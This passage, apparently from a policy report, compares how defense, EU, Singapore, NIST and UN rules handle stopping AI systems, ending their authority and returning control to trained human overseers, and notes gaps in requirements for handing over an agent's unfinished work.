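The table compares the texts on stopping a system, ending its authority and returning control to people:

| Text | Legal force | Stopping | End date | Return of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Binds the department, with waivers | Operators can deactivate functions | For an engagement, as the commander intends | Controls show the system's status and who does what |
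| Red Cross position | Proposal for a treaty | Timely deactivation | Limits on duration | Effective human supervision |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding law, from December 2027 | Stop button and a duty to suspend | None for ordinary use | Trained overseers and a safe state |
| EU AI Act, live facial recognition by police | Binding law | Immediate stop if approval fails | Only as long as strictly necessary | No specific handover rule |
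| Singapore's framework | Guidance | Limits set in advance | A time or session limit | Explicit escalation paths |
| NIST security catalog | Binds federal agencies | Disabling accounts | Automatic for temporary accounts | No specific handover rule |
| Cyber agencies' principles | Guidance | Designs that fail safely | None | Manual skills for use in an outage |

UN Regulation No. 157 is the most detailed on handover, because it requires a car to check that the driver is paying attention before it gives up control. The Department of Defense directive comes closest among the other texts. It requires a weapon's controls to show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. That would help someone who takes over in the middle of a task, though the directive was not written for work that an agent has carried on for weeks.

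Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state, and Article 26 requires that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither requires the agent or its operator to list unfinished work, uncertain results or promises to other people, and neither requires anyone to accept the work. An employer could stop a hiring agent correctly and have a trained recruiter ready to take over, but the recruiter might still have to search the system's logs to find out which applicants the agent had already turned down. The employer must keep those logs for at least six months.
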